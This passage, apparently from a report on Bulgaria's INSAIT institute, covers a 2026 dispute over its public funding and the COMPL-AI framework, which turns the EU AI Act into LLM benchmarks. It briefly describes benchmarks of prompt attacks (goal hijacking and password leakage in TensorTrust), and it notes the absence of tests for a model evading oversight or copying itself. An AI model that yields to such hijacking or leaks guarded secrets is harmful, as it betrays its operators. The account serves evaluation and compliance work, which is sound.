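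On 2 December BRAIT published a summary of a letter it had sent to the government. Its tone was much milder than Dimitrov's. In News.bg's *БРАИТ не иска да овладява INSAIT, а елементарна отчетност и прозрачност* (2026), the association backed the idea of the institute and accepted that basic research takes a long time to yield benefits. It asked for clear reporting of results and transparent rules on intellectual property, and it denied wanting to take INSAIT over. BRAIT's members could benefit from easier access to publicly funded technology, but that interest does not make its request unreasonable.

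Later that day three ministers appeared with Vechev and announced the agreement. The state is to have a member on the Supervisory Board, and INSAIT is to publish its financial reports from its creation onwards. Vechev said that Sofia University does not usually publish separate figures for its units, and that INSAIT had prepared reports for the university, the education ministry and the Swiss partners, but nobody had asked it to make them public. Nikolov noted that neither the ministers nor the institute's leaders accepted any of the criticism, and that it remained unclear how the state would choose its representative.

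Deputy prime minister Alexander Pulev said that INSAIT's leaders had promised the investigators full cooperation (Фокус's *Пулев* (2026)). The government also confirmed that INSAIT would help it bring AI into public administration, so the state is now the institute's customer as well as its funder. Prime minister Rumen Radev and his rival Boyko Borisov, leader of the GERB party, both defended INSAIT and each blamed the other's camp for the attacks, as Mediapool and Mediapool.bg's *Борисов* (2026) reported.

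Vechev and Borislav Petrov replied most fully in a television interview, which Антония Симеонова's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност* (2026) covered on 6 December. Petrov called the criticism a "multi-layered attack" that contained disinformation. They gave different figures for the state money INSAIT had spent, and neither explained the difference. The table converts each sum at the fixed rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro.

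| Sum | Given by | Million leva | Million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| State commitment, 2021–2030 | Ministers | 166 | 85.1 |
| State money provided, 2021–2025 | Ministers | 55.9 | 28.6 |
| State money invested so far | Dimitrov | 168 | 85.9 |
| State money spent in five years | Petrov | 15 | 7.7 |
| State money spent | Vechev | 29.3 | 15 |

Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so one of them may have named the wrong currency. Even the higher figure, though, is only about half of what the ministers say the state provided. By Vechev's figure, about EUR 13.6 million was either left unspent or used for something he did not count, and by Petrov's, almost EUR 21 million was. The published accounts should explain the difference.

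Vechev compared the EUR 15 million with the more than EUR 65 million in investment and donations that he said INSAIT had attracted to Bulgaria, a ratio of more than four to one. This comparison makes the institute look better than it should, because the ratio to the money the state provided is 2.3 to one, and a donation to INSAIT is not a return to the taxpayer.

In the same interview, INSAIT's leaders denied that anyone uses the institute's work to create companies. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with INSAIT's own description of LogicStar and Martian Lawyers Club as spin-offs. The two companies are also in the cities Dimitrov named. Vechev and Petrov may have meant only that no company took protected technology without permission, or that the founders brought only their skills and published ideas. Dimitrov has shown that such companies exist, which INSAIT had itself announced,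 but he has not shown that they owe Bulgaria anything.

INSAIT's accounts may show whether either company has paid the institute, but they are unlikely to show whether either should have, because that depends on the founders' contracts, any licences and the origin of the code.

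## COMPL-AI: turning the EU AI Act into tests

The SRI Lab, INSAIT and LatticeFlow built COMPL-AI together in response to the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it doesn't specify how to measure any of the three or set a minimum score. Legislators often use broad wording to leave judges room to decide individual cases, but engineers need more specific requirements to test a model.

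In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues interpreted the EU AI Act for LLMs and matched benchmarks to the duties they considered measurable. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released the mapping, the code and the first results on 16 October 2024.

### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

The mapping starts from six of the seven ethical principles in Recital 27, part of the Act's preamble. The researchers left out the seventh, accountability, because the Act does not define it. For each principle, they collected the relevant articles and restated them as properties that LLM researchers already study. This produced 18 technical requirements, 12 of them with benchmarks.

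| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; resistance to cyberattack | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; copyright; user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities; interpretability; disclosure of AI; traceability | Explainability; general description; summaries of risks and of evaluations |
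| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

COMPL-AI sets no requirements for human oversight because oversight depends on how an organisation uses a system, and the researchers tested only models. Developers fill in forms describing their model and its environmental impact. The two summaries reuse results from other tests.

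INSAIT's launch announcement (2024) gives the number of benchmarks as 27. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024), an early outside use of the mapping by a Bulgarian AI safety project, also lists 27, but one of them is the environmental form.

The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and for the most capable GPAI models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Companies often build high-risk systems on top of GPAI models, so the researchers combined the duties and labelled each requirement with the groups it covers. A model's overall score can therefore reflect duties that do not apply to it.

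### One duty from article to score

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Much of cybersecurity concerns servers and networks, but the researchers had access only to the models, so they considered only attacks that arrive as text and chose two benchmarks to test for them.

TensorTrust comes from an online game in which a model guards a password and should grant access only to someone who enters it. An attacker can win by getting access without the password (goal hijacking) or by making the model reveal it (prompt leakage). Players produced 126,000 attacks, and a model's score is the share that fail. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios, such as keeping a secret or running a game of rock-paper-scissors, each with fixed rules. The score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks no rule.

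Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.84 on TensorTrust and 0.76 on LLM RuLES, which average to 0.80 for resistance to cyberattack. Combined with its robustness score of 0.81, this gave 0.81 for the principle of technical robustness and safety. The average over the five principles with tests was 0.82.

The 0.80 does not reflect whether a company protects a weak model with a filter that blocks suspicious messages, or runs a strong model on a badly secured server. It is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for judging whether a finished system complies with Article 15.

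### Why explainability has no test

Recital 27 calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability". Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where applicable, how it can provide information that helps to explain its output. Guldimann and colleagues left explainability without a benchmark, saying that the law does not specify how much explanation is appropriate and that there is no adequate tool for explaining an LLM's output or measuring how good an explanation is. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because the reasons it gives may not be what led to the answer.

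For the related requirement of interpretability, the researchers used a substitute called calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 45 right, and is 60% confident in another 40 and gets 24 right. The first group has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

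Calibration is easy to compute but a poor measure of what Article 13 requires. A perfectly calibrated model could give a bank a 90% probability that a customer will default without giving any reason the customer could dispute. The researchers acknowledge that calibration does not capture all of interpretability.

Corrigibility has a weaker basis in the law. In Article 7, the word describes whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome of a system's use, one factor in deciding whether that use counts as high-risk. The Act does not require developers to make their systems corrigible, and the researchers found no clear technical definition to test.

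### The 12 models of October 2024

The team tested nine open models and three closed ones. Developers have long since replaced them all, so the results now matter mainly for what they show about the method. The table shows results for five of the 12.

| Model | Overall | Robustness | Cyberattack | Fairness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
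| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

A higher score is always better, so 0.98 on toxicity means the model rarely produced toxic text. All 12 models scored at least 0.96 on toxicity, probably because developers had trained their chatbots to avoid it. Small, older models did worst on robustness.

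No model scored above 0.63 on fairness, mainly because of a test that checked whether people with different protected characteristics got the same recommendations. No model scored above 0.41 on that test, and Mistral-7B scored 0.02. Every model scored at least 0.68 on the other test, which checked whether a person's sex affected the model's judgement of their income. The fairness score is the average of the two, so its validity depends heavily on whether identical recommendations are a good measure of fairness.

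All 12 models got a perfect score for user privacy, but the researchers considered this test largely ineffective. They gave each model a name and checked whether it produced the person's email address, without knowing whether the address had been in its training data. The test also doesn't measure a model's ability to infer personal facts from ordinary text, which Robin Staab, one of the lead authors, had demonstrated with colleagues a year earlier.

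The overall score is a plain average, which the researchers justified by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. Each principle counts for a fifth, so privacy and well-being together make up 40% of the score even though the models hardly differ on them. Averaging also lets a good result make up for a bad one, but under the law a developer cannot excuse a breach of one duty by doing very well on another.

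Missing results distort some comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.90 for robustness and Claude 3 Opus scores 0.81, but the researchers could run only two of the five robustness tests on Claude. On those two tests, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.825 and Claude averages 0.815.

Both models scored higher on the public leaderboard than in the paper. DeepLearning.AI's article *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* gives each a total of 0.89 and notes that the totals differ from the paper's. Leaving out traceability, a requirement that covers watermarks and on which every model scored 0, brings both totals in the paper to 0.89. LatticeFlow, which published the leaderboard, probably omitted it. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, so the omission would make the models look closer to compliance than they were.

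### Who did the work, and what they disclosed

The paper has 12 authors. Seven list ETH Zurich as an affiliation, three list LatticeFlow and three list INSAIT; Martin Vechev lists both ETH Zurich and INSAIT. Of the six lead authors, five were at ETH Zurich, one (Velko Vechev) was at LatticeFlow and none were at INSAIT. At least one benchmark, which checks whether a model contradicts itself, comes from earlier research by Martin Vechev's group. This suggests that most of the research came from Zurich.

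Neither the title page nor the body of the paper mentions that Martin Vechev co-founded LatticeFlow. The launch announcement, which LatticeFlow AI (2024) also published, introduces him as a professor at ETH Zurich and the founder and scientific director of INSAIT. It identifies only Petar Tsankov as a co-founder of the company.

Martin Vechev, the most prominent academic on the COMPL-AI paper, had helped found LatticeFlow and stood to gain from its success if he still held shares. The paper openly lists LatticeFlow alongside two academic institutions, but readers may assume from that list that the academics were independent of the company.

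LatticeFlow's interest in selling evaluations could encourage a team to present a loosely related benchmark as a measure of a legal duty. The paper gives little sign of this. Its authors name duties they could not test and call some of their own tests inconclusive. They published the mapping and the code, so critics can inspect every choice. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. These are good reasons to doubt that the test was rigged, but the paper should still have included a sentence disclosing Vechev's role.

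LatticeFlow has been less careful in its publicity. The researchers wrote that a public leaderboard was not their main aim and that they could not use scores to judge compliance, but the company published a leaderboard at the launch. On its *About us* page, LatticeFlow says it developed COMPL-AI "in partnership with ETH Zurich and INSAIT".

The commercial link has since become more direct, and LatticeFlow AI now helps to interpret the law, sells tests based on it and lobbies over its future. In April 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched AI Atlas, a free registry of AI rules and matching tests that builds on COMPL-AI and includes Article 15. Customers run the registry's ready-made evaluations through the company's platform. The company has also joined an industry group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, where it said it would argue for "lean, actionable regulatory rules". It also promised to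 keep COMPL-AI open source.

### The DeepSeek study

On 4 February 2025, LatticeFlow AI published *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*. It covers two distilled versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The 8B version, with 8 billion parameters, started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 14B version from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

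The two models ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and below average for bias. They were more biased than the models they started from and more vulnerable to goal hijacking and prompt leakage, but they did better on toxicity. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek's further training made some properties worse. The results do not cover the full R1 model.

INSAIT described the study as a joint investigation with LatticeFlow, while LatticeFlow wrote that it had performed the evaluation itself. Both used the term "compliance gaps", which is too strong because the Act's duties for GPAI models did not yet apply. Its cybersecurity duties also cover only high-risk systems and GPAI models with systemic risk, and models this small are unlikely to be classified as having systemic risk. The study is better read as a warning to companies that planned to build on these models.

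### A welcome without official status

At the launch, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024) added that the Commission had known about the project throughout its development but could not verify outside tools. In Bulgaria, BGNES's *Bulgaria's INSAIT with a breakthrough in EU regulation for artificial intelligence* reported that the EU's AI Office saw the project as a starting point for similar rules, though Regnier's statement contains no such commitment.

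COMPL-AI still had no official status in late 2026. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA* that the EU does not fund it and that it is not part of the harmonised standards, the technical norms companies can follow to show compliance.

The researchers had hoped to influence the Code of Practice for GPAI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* describes the Code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties. There is no public evidence that the Code's drafters, the standards bodies or the AI Office adopted COMPL-AI's mapping or tests. COMPL-AI's developers do plan to add tests for the Code's safety and security chapter.

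The EU has been building its own capacity to test models. According to Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game*, the Commission says that the AI Office has advanced evaluation capabilities, and in July 2025 it announced a €9 million tender for technical evaluation. LatticeFlow AI's *The US and EU Agree* reported that the EU activated a 60-member scientific panel on 1 June 2026 to help assess systemic risks.

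In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI, says EU evaluators begin with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and measure how much a model would help an attacker. COMPL-AI's average over general benchmarks cannot measure this.

The EU has postponed many of the duties that COMPL-AI covers. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Scytale's *EU AI Act updates*. The software consultancy Software Improvement Group says it entered into force on 27 July. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028, according to SureCloud's *EU AI Act complete compliance guide*. The duties for GPAI models have applied since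 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The delay gives standards bodies more time to produce official tests, which could make COMPL-AI's interpretation less important.

### Criticism, a new version and use in a bank

Independent researchers have questioned whether popular benchmarks can provide evidence of compliance. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used an LLM to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

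Three of the six benchmarks, MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, were in COMPL-AI's original suite. The study did not assess the whole suite, and the zeros are partly due to the lack of specialised tests of dangerous capabilities in its sample. But COMPL-AI had no tests for these capabilities either, so the criticism applies to it too.

By early 2026 the developers were rebuilding the suite. According to the *COMPL-AI* project page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), the new version runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and replaces benchmarks that had become too easy or had leaked into training data. Old and new scores are not comparable, because even tests with the same name may work differently.

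The new list includes tests of honesty and factual accuracy but, so far, none for privacy, copyright, training data or watermarks. These were the requirements on which the first version's tests did not distinguish between models. Nine of the 27 tests now listed measure general capabilities, up from five, even though the original paper criticised developers for concentrating on capabilities.

The best evidence that COMPL-AI is useful in practice comes from the French bank BNP Paribas, where Quériaux and colleagues built a dashboard that uses its requirements to help staff review LLMs before deployment. In an earlier review, someone asked why a model scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and a colleague had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers behind the score.

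In a small trial, ten employees answered 42 of 60 questions about test results correctly with the dashboard, compared with 27 using the raw files. Nine of them were AI researchers, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the dashboard works for compliance staff. The bank's team also replaced the equal weights in the overall score with 35% for resistance to cyberattack, 25% for toxicity and 20% each for privacy and robustness. Open code makes this kind of change possible, and the new weights show that an overall score depends on what its designers consider important.

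### INSAIT and regulators in Bulgaria

COMPL-AI is INSAIT's most substantial work on AI regulation. Most of INSAIT's other work with public authorities supplies them with AI. Bulgaria's tax agency, for instance, uses BgGPT on its own hardware, which INSAIT presents as a way to prevent data leaks. INSAIT's *The Ombudsman of the Republic of Bulgaria and the Executive Director* reports that Borislav Petrov also discussed possible AI rules with Ombudsman Velislava Delcheva, but such a meeting is much less than a formal advisory role.

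Bulgaria has been slow to create the regulators that INSAIT might advise. BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems* reported that the working group for drafting national rules had not started work, although the deadline was March 2026. *AI laws and regulation in Bulgaria*, a guide by the law firm CMS, noted that the country had yet to name the authorities that will enforce the Act. GATE, another Bulgarian institute, is also active in this field, and Novinite's *How Bulgaria's GATE Institute is Shaping Europe's New AI Regulations* credits it with a part in the EU's rules.
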